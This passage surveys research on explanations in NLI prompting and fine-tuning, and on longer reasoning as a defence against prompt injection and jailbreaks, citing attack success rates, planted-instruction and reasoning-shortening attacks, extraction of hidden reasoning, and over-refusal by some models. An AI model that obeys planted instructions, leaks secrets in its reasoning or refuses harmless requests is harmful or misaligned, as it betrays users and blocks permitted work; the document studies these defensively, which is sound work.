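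GPT-3.5's average accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.7% with these prompts. The average covers SNLI, QQP and eight challenge sets, counting each round of ANLI separately. Four open-weight models gained between 3.3 and 6.8 points. GPT-3.5 improved from 72.4% to 76.0% on HANS and from 42.9% to 54.0% on PAWS, but fell from 81.5% to 79.0% on ordinary QQP.

The usual way to improve a prompt is to pick worked examples that resemble the new question, but this did not protect against cues. The best such method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on SNLI from 71.9% to 77.4%, but lowered its average on the NLI challenge sets from 61.4% to 59.5%. With explanations, accuracy was 75.5% on SNLI and averaged 69.8% on the challenge sets.

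The wording of the explanations mattered a lot. When people wrote all eight, three of the five models did worse on average than with no explanations. He and colleagues noticed that models given the human explanations tended to copy the input instead of explaining it. For the premise "None of them supported her", one model wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations without human examples to follow, they were long and sometimes inconsistent, and four of the five models did worse than with no explanations. Yet three out of four human raters had preferred GPT-3.5's explanations to human ones, so an explanation that people like does not necessarily work well in a prompt.

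Explanations also have to match their examples. When He and colleagues swapped explanations between examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations, even though the prompt contained the same text as before the swap. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found a milder effect. Compared with matching explanations, swapped ones usually lowered accuracy, by an amount that varied with the dataset, and explanations from a different task always lowered it.

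### An explanation for every label

A model that writes a single explanation may commit to a label too early. If it starts to explain why a sentence pair is an entailment, it will probably answer "entailment". In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) had the model explain every possible label before choosing one.

Consider the HANS pair in which the judge pays the actor. The case for entailment might be that both sentences describe a payment between the same two people. The case for "neutral" might be that the actor could have paid the judge on some other occasion, and the case for contradiction that the judge was the one who paid. With all three written out, the weakness of the first is easier to detect. (HANS accepts either of the other two labels.)

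With *L* labels, the model draws a set of explanations z₁, …, z_L for the input *x* and then chooses

ŷ = argmax_y p̂(y | z₁, …, z_L, x),

where p̂ is the model's probability given the worked examples in the prompt. He and colleagues' method has the same form with a single *z*. In practice the model writes the explanations one after another and then the label. The eight worked examples show it how, because GPT-4o has written an explanation for each label of each example, including the wrong labels.

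Some of these explanations are therefore arguments for something false, written on request. *EVADE* (2025), which uses explanations to find errors in NLI data, instead lets the model decline when it considers a label unjustified. Honda and Oka need all the arguments because the model has to compare them. Other researchers have given people arguments for and against an answer, which is a different task from helping a model classify.

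The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over four sets of worked examples.

| Dataset | No explanations | One explanation | One for every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary) | 90.95 | 90.00 | 90.25 |
| HANS | 88.05 | 86.35 | 88.85 |
| ANLI round 1 | 70.67 | 75.58 | 77.40 |
| ANLI round 2 | 61.05 | 63.87 | 67.61 |
| ANLI round 3 | 61.58 | 65.07 | 67.70 |
| QQP (ordinary) | 83.65 | 82.75 | 78.85 |
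| PAWS | 65.15 | 63.80 | 70.85 |

Explanations helped most clearly on ANLI. On HANS, GPT-4o already did well without explanations, and adding them changed its score by less than the score varied between sets of worked examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash started lower on HANS and improved from 73.05% to 85.40% with explanations.

Honda and Oka also tested simpler methods on ANLI. In round 2, GPT-4o scored 65.62% when it wrote three single explanations and took a vote. It scored 65.55% when the prompt contained no explanations but ended with "Let's think step by step", slightly more than with one explanation per example. Single explanations therefore added little for a model that could already reason when asked. Telling GPT-4o to consider each label, without examples of how to do so, also gave 65.55%, because it often wrote general steps instead. The full method's lead of about 2 points is close to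 the variation between sets of examples, but it held in all three rounds.

When the researchers read GPT-4o's outputs, they found that explaining every label made it examine details more closely. With a single explanation, it often chose "neutral" because the premise did not state the hypothesis outright. With several, it would calculate the answer from dates in the text. The closer reading sometimes went too far. GPT-4o concluded that a film was not in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, a sensible inference that did not match the official label. In other cases it used facts that were not in the premise, which the task doesn't allow.

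### What the extra explanations cost

Explaining both labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy on PAWS by 5.70 points and lowered it on QQP by 4.80. If a share *q* of inputs resembles PAWS and the rest resembles QQP, accuracy changes by 5.70*q* − 4.80(1 − *q*) points, which is a net gain only when *q* exceeds about 46%. Few ordinary collections of questions are likely to contain that many difficult, PAWS-like pairs.

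Honda and Oka suggest that on ordinary data, following the patterns in the worked examples is already a good strategy, and that explanations written by a language model may pull the answers away from those patterns. They also mention that many NLI pairs are ambiguous, although the datasets give each pair a single label. Another possibility is that a model required to argue that two questions differ will nearly always find some difference. This would help on PAWS, where small differences change the meaning, and hurt on QQP if the annotators ignored such differences.

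The drop in performance varies between models. GPT-4o lost less than a point on SNLI, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 7.10 points and Microsoft's Phi-4 lost 5.00. Phi-4 also lost more than 10 points on QQP. The weakest of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, even fell on PAWS, from 48.55% to 41.95%. Honda and Oka conclude that the method needs a model that reasons well. It also needs a fixed and fairly short list of possible answers, and each additional label means more text to generate.

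### Fine-tuning on explanations

Explanations can also go into the training data. Ross and colleagues used human-written examples to train models to write a label and then an explanation. With little data, this made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on NLI. With more data, it made every model except the larger BART worse on some measures, including accuracy on test questions where the cues point to the wrong label. Results on commonsense questions were less consistent, but there too this training tended to do harm when there was more data.

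Ludan and colleagues found gains with a different design. They planted a cue in 1,000 training examples so that it predicted the label perfectly, then tested the model on data without that pattern. One cue was the length of the text, and another was whether its first verb was in the present tense. Models fine-tuned with explanations wrote the explanation before the label. On e-SNLI, the largest GPT-3 averaged 71.4% accuracy across four such cues after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.4% after fine-tuning with explanations. The correlation between its answers and the cue fell from 0.494 to 0.179. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 79.1%. Accuracy did not improve on a task of judging which of two sentences is more plausible, where the model had hardly used the cues.

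In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) put the label first, as Ross and colleagues did, but got large gains on most of their challenge sets. On ANLI round 2, explanations raised the accuracy of T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter Google model, from 58.9% to 72.5%.

| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues | Kavumba and colleagues |
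|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Label first | Explanation first | Label first |
| Parameters | 140 to 774 million | 110 million to 175 billion | 60 million to 11 billion |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 (NLI) | 1,000 | A third of e-SNLI and ANLI |
| Cues | Already in the data | One planted, perfectly predictive | Already in the data |

Putting the label before the explanation doesn't rule out a benefit, since Kavumba and colleagues found gains with that order. An explanation written after the label cannot change that label, but training on explanations changes the model's parameters, so it can affect the label in either order.

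Ross and colleagues and Ludan and colleagues both found that larger models benefit more from explanation training. When the data contained no planted cue, this training lowered the smallest GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, by an average of 13.2 points, compared with 1.75 for the largest. But Kavumba and colleagues reported gains on several challenge sets even for a 125-million-parameter BART.

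The amount of data and the strength of the cue probably explain more of the difference. With 1,000 examples, the first two studies largely agree on NLI. Ludan and colleagues did not test larger training sets, and explanations only began to help when the correlation between their cue and the label exceeded about 0.8. When a cue predicts the label perfectly, only the explanations can show the model that the cue is irrelevant. The cues already in SNLI have exceptions, and 100,000 examples contain many of them. A model can learn from those exceptions without explanations, while writing explanations gives it a second task to learn. This account fits both studies but cannot be complete, because Kavumba and colleagues still found gains when training on roughly 180,000 e-SNLI pairs.

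The type of model also matters. In Ross and colleagues' study, explanations made the T5 models worse on HANS with any amount of data. On one part of HANS, Kavumba and colleagues' T5-3B likewise fell from 38.6% to 17.1%, while a large BART rose from 22.4% to 63.8%. No study changed only the order, so its effect is unknown.

The content of the explanations matters in fine-tuning as it does in prompts. When Ludan and colleagues replaced each example's explanation with one from another example with the same label, the average gain on CREAK and e-SNLI fell from 10.25 points to 2.85. Ross and colleagues' larger BART did worse on most measures with shuffled explanations than with none. But even good explanations can have the wrong effect. Human rationales made Chen and colleagues' bottleneck model select more of the planted text.

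### Repairing altered text

An attacker can exploit a model's sensitivity to single words by changing words in the input. In *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) tried to block such attacks by giving the classifier only another model's written explanation of a premise and hypothesis. The attacks replaced words with close substitutes until the label changed. With the best explanation-writing model, the success rate of one attack on the hypothesis fell from 88.46% to 81.46%. Accuracy under that attack was still only 16.31%, and accuracy on unaltered text fell from 90.13% to 87.97%.

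*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reasoning model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to repair text before another model reads it. DeepSeek-Reasoner checks the characters, words, sentence structure and meaning in turn and decides whether someone has tampered with the text. It then writes a cleaned version and a short explanation of its changes. In one example, it corrected "gaol" to "goal" in a question about New Year's resolutions.

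The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of texts that GPT-3.5 classified correctly before the attack but got wrong after it. Across three sets of short texts, the repair step lowered the average rate from 37.27% to 24.21%, and from 42.87% to 24.31% for a stronger version of the attack. On long film reviews, the rate fell from 38.71% to 30.11%. The baseline had no defense, so these figures do not show how much of the protection came from the written reasoning. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that better results have been reported on some datasets for an earlier repair method that gives no explanations.

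They also did not test the system on unaltered text, where a repair can change what the writer meant. In one attacked review, the system correctly replaced "hate" with "love" because the rest of the review was favorable. But a sincere reviewer can also praise most of a film and end by saying they hated it. The system might reverse that reviewer's verdict and give a plausible explanation for doing so.

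Two annotators also read the explanations for 40 successful defenses and said whether they would trust the system on similar inputs. An item counted as trusted if either annotator said yes. The reported trust rate was 72.5%, compared with 42.5% for explanations written without step-by-step reasoning. These rates do not measure reliance, because the annotators never had to decide whether to accept a repair, and the sample included no failed repairs that they should have rejected.

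## Longer reasoning as a defence against attacks

Filtering and repair change the text before a model answers, whereas a reasoning model can leave misleading text in place and decide how to handle it in its chain of thought. Researchers have tested this mainly against prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get the model to break its safety rules.

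Reasoning might help because it gives the model time to separate instructions from data and to apply a stated rule to an unfamiliar case. In an example from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers and then to calculate 66 × 53. The attacker had filled the marked part with similar problems, all answered "42". In its chain of thought, the model considered answering 42, then worked out that the pattern was in the part it should ignore, and calculated 3,498.

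### More reasoning against stronger attacks

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. They varied how long the models reasoned and, separately, how much effort the attacker spent. They did not train the models against these attacks.

| Task | Attacker's goal | Attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and harder math problems | The answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7 | Length of the planted examples, number of attempts, or steps of automatic optimization |
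| Questions with a web page that contains the answer | A fixed word in place of the answer | Number of planted instructions |
| Requests that may break a safety policy | A useful answer to a harmful request | Length of the planted examples, or number of attempts |

On the math problems, stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned longer. The success rate of the web page attacks also fell to zero in most settings. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by 7, however, the success rate rose at first and fell only with more reasoning, because models that hardly reasoned could not carry out the extra step.

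The most powerful attack assumed full access to the model. The attacker directly optimized the numbers that represent the planted tokens inside the model, rather than choosing words. Longer reasoning also helped against this attack on nearly all tasks, but an attacker who controlled enough of these tokens still did well even at the highest levels of reasoning in the study.

### Where the rules are unclear

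Results were different for requests that may or may not break a safety policy. An attacking model had up to 25 attempts to reword a harmful request so that the answer would still be relevant to the original. The attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the policy. Much of the requested information has both good and bad uses, and the policy may allow an answer if the request shows no harmful intent. In one case the grader counted a general account of plagiarism as help with cheating, although the account contained nothing illegal. Well-known jailbreaks were easier to resist. When the researchers combined 35 of them with 60 harmful requests, robustness rose almost steadily as reasoning increased.

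Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but close to 16 at each of the three levels in between. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

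The paper lists four conditions for a safe response under attack:

1. The model can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
2. Rules exist that settle what is allowed and which instruction takes priority.
3. The model knows these rules.
4. The model can apply them to new cases, including ones that an attacker has made deliberately unusual.

The experiments show that reasoning can help with the fourth condition, but they did not test whether it helps with the other three. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who needs time to apply the law well but is not responsible for writing it. In the math tasks, the prompt stated the rule and marked the text it applied to, so only the fourth condition was in doubt. This may be why attacks on those tasks could fail almost completely.

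Ordinary irrelevant text comes without markers or a rule. In tests by Lee and colleagues, distractors made Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, much worse at answering questions about several documents but barely affected its results on a mathematics exam. The tests did not compare the model with a version that could not reason, so they show only that reasoning does not prevent distraction. The difference between the tasks fits the four conditions, because a model can usually tell from a math problem which facts it needs but cannot tell from a question about documents which document to believe.

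An attacker can also target the reasoning process by making the model reason less. This type of attack worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview, and an operator can detect it because the reasoning is unusually short. Very long reasoning can also be a warning sign. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. In the longest cases, the models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. A strong attack might cause both the loop and the failure, so the comparison does not show that the extra length caused the failure.

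### When attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides the chains of thought of its o1 models from users. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, examined what happens when the chain is visible. They tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and controlled the length of the reasoning with budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, a program ended the reasoning and asked for the answer. If the model was about to stop early, the program added "Wait" to make it continue.

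Judged by their final answers, these smaller models benefited as well. With the largest reasoning budget, Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, compared with about 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain against planted instructions to the prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% at every budget.

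The researchers then judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer, counting a case as a failure if the reasoning contained the unwanted content. On this measure, the prompt-injection robustness of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20% to 40%.

A simple probability explains the direction. Let *p* be the smallest chance that any one token reveals something harmful, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one such token in a chain of *L* tokens is then at least

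1 − (1 − p)^L.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens and about 80% for one of 16,000. Even if the risk varies from token to token, the total risk cannot fall as the chain gets longer, because later tokens cannot erase a leak. Some decline is therefore built into the measure, and the experiment is useful for showing how large that decline is.

How much the decline matters depends on the attacker's aim. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final output, so it does little damage if the model mentions the instruction in its reasoning and then rejects it. The model may need to discuss the instruction to reject it. But a secret key is exposed as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and the reasoning can contain dangerous details even if the final answer is a refusal.

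Hiding the chain does not remove these risks entirely. Some models can call outside tools while they reason, and an unsafe call takes effect before the model gives its final answer. When the researchers simulated such calls, the robustness of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as the budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. People can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants extracted it at least 10 times from each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

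Developers can also use the extra computation to run several reasoning chains and take a vote among their answers. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this gives only limited protection against prompt injection, because a planted instruction pushes all the chains toward the same mistake. In one case, four out of five responses carried out the attacker's task. The paper's own method samples responses under varied system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) and selects the one that best fits the user's task, which let it choose the one correct response in that case.

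### Robust models may gain more

Longer reasoning also helped, but only modestly, in Zaremba and colleagues' tests with images, where the attacks were small changes to the pixels of photographs. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these attacks fooled a version of o1 with image input 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning.

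McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning cannot restore information that the model never extracted from the image. They gave an altered photograph of a water bird to LLaVA, an image-and-text model not trained against attacks, and it described the bird as a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working only from that description, chose the label "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. When the description came from a model heavily trained against such attacks, Claude named the bird correctly with more reasoning.

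They hypothesise that extra computation helps more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. A model that is already fairly robust should therefore gain more from extra computation. They compared three versions of LLaVA in two experiments. In the first, the attacker changed an image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer, and the researchers added computation by repeating a protective rule in the prompt five times. In the second, the models classified 200 altered images with and without a chain of thought.

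| Training against attacks | Steps needed to fool the model, without and with the repeated rule | Accuracy in %, without and with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 → 7.4 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| Light | 6.7 → 9.2 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Heavy | 25.4 → 63.2 | 62.0 → 73.0 |

The first experiment clearly supports the hypothesis, although repeating a rule is not the same as reasoning. The second gives weaker support. Only the two models with protective training had a statistically significant gain at the 1% level, but the gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11.0 points are fairly close for a test with 200 images.

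The most direct test used InternVL 3.5, an image-and-text model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after the researchers had trained its vision component against attacks. On an altered picture of a weevil, the protected model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it 4 times, stated that the snout was absent, and answered incorrectly.

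The hypothesis is complicated by some versions of InternVL whose training put more weight on resisting attacks, which started out more robust but gained less from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. So initial robustness seems to help up to a point, after which reasoning can add less.

### Teaching a model the rules

A model can apply a safety rule only if it knows the rule. Developers can put the rules in every prompt or train the model to recall and reason about them. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the second method, called deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model with the relevant rules in its prompt writes chains of thought that refer to them, and a second model selects the good ones. The developers fine-tune on these chains with the rules removed from the prompt, much as STaR removes its hints. They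 then use reinforcement learning with a judge model that has access to the rules.

OpenAI reported that models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. Some unsafe behavior remains. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior to the base model (the model before this training) and uses that idea to improve safety when the model answers.

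OpenAI's result concerns a whole training method, so it does not show how much the written reasoning contributes. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared four open-weight models with reasoning on and off, and none improved consistently at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning tended to comply too readily, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse too readily. Reasoning mostly made a model more permissive or more cautious, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

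The same study examined how early in its reasoning a model decides whether to refuse. The researchers sampled eight chains for each prompt, cut them off at different points and had the model answer from there. After the first 20% of a chain, the model's repeated answers already agreed almost completely on whether to refuse. The paper concludes that most of the later text is rationalization after the fact. In effect, such a chain follows the predict-then-explain order even though the final answer comes last. An early decision can still be sound, since some requests are clear enough to need no further thought.

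Decisions about planted instructions seem to come later. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in outcomes was already fixed when an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) read the planted instruction. Turning reasoning on lowered this share by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.46, so part of the decision had moved into the reasoning. In most runs that ended in compliance, and nearly half of those that ended in resistance, the agent discussed the instruction early without having settled what to do. A monitor that reads only the start of the chain could therefore detect that the agent has noticed the attack, but not whether it will obey.

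The two findings are compatible. A model may recognize a harmful request at once, while a planted instruction conflicts with the user's task and gives the model something to weigh up. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* proposes a similar explanation for its own result but does not test it causally.

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were used only to classify prompts as attacks or harmless, and every model scored higher with reasoning off. The study allowed only small amounts of reasoning (1,024 tokens for the Google and Anthropic models and a "low" setting for OpenAI's), so longer reasoning might have produced a different result.

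### Prompt injection in 2026

Developers now publish some of these comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the results of prompt injections against agents with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without any protection outside the model.

| Setting | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
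|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 17.44 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Opus 4.8 | 7.14 | 6.21 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 6.04 |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Opus 5 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Using a web browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 17.8 |
| Using a web browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
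| Using a web browser | Opus 5 | 3.70 | 4.30 |

Reasoning had no consistent effect on attacks against Opus 4.8. It cut their success rate by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 38 to 23 of 40 in coding and rose from 60 to 81 of 129 in the browser, so a few unusual scenarios cannot explain the reversal. It is hard to say what caused the difference, because the attacks differed as well as the tasks. An automated attacker that had practiced on earlier models produced the coding attacks, while professional human testers wrote the browser attacks.

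For Opus 5, the differences are too small to mean much. All successful attacks on its use of a graphical interface came from one of the 14 scenarios. The results may also understate the contrast between the settings, since models sometimes reason even when reasoning is "off". *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines this problem in six models with explicit controls for reasoning.

Other changes had larger and more reliable effects than reasoning. With reasoning on, the attack success rate in the browser fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Anthropic's strongest protection for browsers combines detectors that look for planted instructions in incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It lowered the rate to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and to zero for Opus 5, with reasoning on or off. These tests are deliberately hard, because attackers get many attempts and, in some settings,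 can tune their attacks to the exact scenarios. Still, zero successful attacks on 129 scenarios does not rule out a successful attack elsewhere.

A separate benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers, allows some comparison between companies. It contains 1,130 attacks that had worked against more than one model. Anthropic reports that, with reasoning on for all models, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional protections, but the others may have had some.

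Companies' own figures are harder to compare because the companies test different things. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI later added more results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks in the chat rarely succeeded, while attacks through tools and outside content did so more often.

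Comparisons with reasoning off may become rarer. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1, released after Opus 5, as its most robust model to that point on the Gray Swan benchmark, but offers it only with reasoning on. The prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1 also include a fallback that can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8. They therefore measure a system of models and filters, and how much reasoning contributes to the result is unknown.

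## Judging an answer by the explanation that comes with it

An explanation that does not improve a model's accuracy can still help in judging its answer. Ye and Durrett came to this use after testing whether explanations help models reason about a text. Wei and colleagues had already found large gains from written steps in mathematics, but for three of the four models Ye and Durrett tested, explanations helped only a little or made the answers worse.

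### Small gains for most models

The researchers used three tasks with 250 test questions each. For the first, a synthetic task, a program wrote short passages about who does what to whom. In one passage, Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student, and the question is who hangs out with a student. Other people in the passage also hang out with someone or know a student, so the model has to combine the right two sentences. The second task was an adversarial version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with the two real paragraphs and two similar decoys. The researchers chose these questions so that a model prompted without explanations got half of them wrong. The third task was e-SNLI.

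The table shows the percentage of right answers when the worked examples in the prompt had no explanation, an explanation before the answer, or an explanation after it.

| Model | Explanation | Synthetic | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | None | 40.5 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| OPT | Before | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| OPT | After | 40.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | None | 49.5 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3 | Before | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
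| GPT-3 | After | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | None | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| InstructGPT | Before | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| InstructGPT | After | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | None | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Before | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | After | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

(In the text of the paper, Ye and Durrett give InstructGPT's rise on HotpotQA as 56.8 to 59.4, but those are its e-SNLI figures.)

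Only text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, scored higher on every task when it explained before answering. Explaining first lowered the other three models' scores on e-SNLI, and InstructGPT lost 15 points. Many of the smaller differences mean little, because scores varied by several points with the choice of worked examples. OpenAI had not described how text-davinci-002 differed from InstructGPT, so the researchers did not try to account for its advantage. They suggested that gains were smaller than in mathematics because tasks such as addition resemble running a program, while these tasks depend on reading a passage correctly.

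### Factuality and consistency

The researchers then checked whether the explanations were factual (grounded in the passage) and consistent (entailing the answer). They used a program for the synthetic task and read InstructGPT's explanations themselves for HotpotQA. They did not judge factuality on e-SNLI, where explanations often rely on common knowledge that appears in neither sentence. Each row of the table gives InstructGPT's results, in percent, for one set of worked examples.

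| Task | Explanation | Right answers | Factual | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Before | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| Synthetic | After | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| HotpotQA | Before | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 |
| HotpotQA | After | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| e-SNLI | After | 62.0 | not judged | 98.8 |

Explanations usually supported the answer, but they often misstated the passage. In one synthetic passage, Eric answers Kevin, who is a pilot, and Sarah answers Amy, who is an engineer. When asked who answers a pilot, the model wrote "Sarah, because Amy is a pilot and Sarah answers Amy." The explanation supports the answer only because it changes Amy's job. Other explanations were accurate but didn't support the answer. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, then chose Atzerodt.

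Factuality turned out to be informative about the answer. On HotpotQA, with the explanation first, factuality and correctness matched in 80.0% of cases, meaning that the explanation was factual and the answer right, or neither. Assuming that every answer was right would have matched in only 62.0%. Together with the percentages in the table, the 80.0% determines how the 250 cases divide:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
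|---|---|---|
| Explanation factual | 152 | 47 |
| Explanation not factual | 3 | 48 |

A nonfactual explanation therefore almost always came with a wrong answer (48 of 51), while a factual one came with a right answer only 76% of the time (152 of 199). A perfect check of factuality could have raised accuracy from 62% to 76% by withholding the fifth of answers with nonfactual explanations, but no further, because the other 47 errors came with factual explanations. Inconsistent explanations also usually came with wrong answers (19 of 22), but they were too rare for a consistency check to catch many errors.

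### Rejecting answers with false explanations

On the synthetic task, a program can check an explanation by looking for each of its two statements in the passage. Ye and Durrett took InstructGPT's five most probable answers, each followed by its explanation, and went down the list until they found one whose explanation was factual. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. So an explanation could change which answer was chosen, even though the model wrote it after the answer.

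The prompt that gave the highest accuracy produced explanations that were less useful for checking answers. When the researchers reversed the two statements in the example explanations, InstructGPT's accuracy when it explained before answering fell from 58.5% to 50.6%. But the factuality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer in 97.2% of cases, up from 66.5%. With the reversed order, the explanation nearly always fitted the answer, so a wrong answer almost always came with a false statement about the passage.

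### Scoring an explanation by word overlap

Explanations on the other tasks do not copy whole sentences, so the researchers used word overlap as a rough substitute for factuality. For a sentence E of an explanation and the paragraphs P of the passage, the score is

v(E) = max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E|,

the largest share of the sentence's words that occur in any one paragraph. The score *v* of the whole explanation is that of its lowest-scoring sentence, since one false sentence is enough to make an explanation nonfactual.

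One HotpotQA question asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. The passage identifies the manga as *Seito Shokun!* and gives it 24 volumes, which count as chapters here. A decoy paragraph about a different title contains the number 64. InstructGPT explained that the most famous manga is *Seito Shokun!* and that "Seito Shokun! has 64 chapters", and it answered 64.

These counts leave out punctuation, possessive endings and the words "first" and "second". Six of the eight words in the explanation's opening sentence occur in the paragraph about Shōji, which gives 0.75. The second sentence, which is false, has five words, of which "Seito", "Shokun" and "chapters" occur in the paragraph about the manga, which gives 0.6. The whole explanation therefore scores 0.6. With the correct number, the second sentence would score 0.8 and the explanation 0.75. This one word changes the score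 only because the method considers one paragraph at a time. If the false sentence were compared with the whole passage, "64" would count as a match and the sentence would also score 0.8.

The score can even favor the false explanation over a true one that is worded differently from the paragraph. For example, "Her series Seito Shokun runs to 24 chapters" shares only four of its eight words with the paragraph and scores 0.5. Overlap measures copying, which is related to factuality only if the model tends to copy when it is right.

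### How much the score adds on e-SNLI

A small trained model, the calibrator, combines the overlap score with the model's own probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

Here *p* is the list of probabilities for the possible labels, [p; v] is that list with the overlap score added at the end, and W and b contain the learned parameters. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. With three labels, there are only 15 parameters to learn, so a few dozen extra labelled examples are enough, and none of them needs a human explanation.

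On e-SNLI, the calibrator can change which label comes out on top, so the researchers measured its accuracy.

| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 32 | 56.8 |
| Explanation after the answer | 32 | 59.4 |
| No explanations, calibrated on probabilities | 128 | 63.9 |
| Explanation after the answer, calibrated on probabilities | 128 | 65.4 |
| Explanation after the answer, calibrated on probabilities and overlap | 128 | 68.5 |

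The full method gained 11.7 points over the plain prompt, but calibration on probabilities alone reached 65.4%, and the overlap score added the last 3.1 points. With only 32 labelled examples, the overlap score added nothing (64.2% with it and 64.4% without). The fairest comparison for explanations as a whole is with the calibrated prompt that had none, where the gain is 4.6 points.

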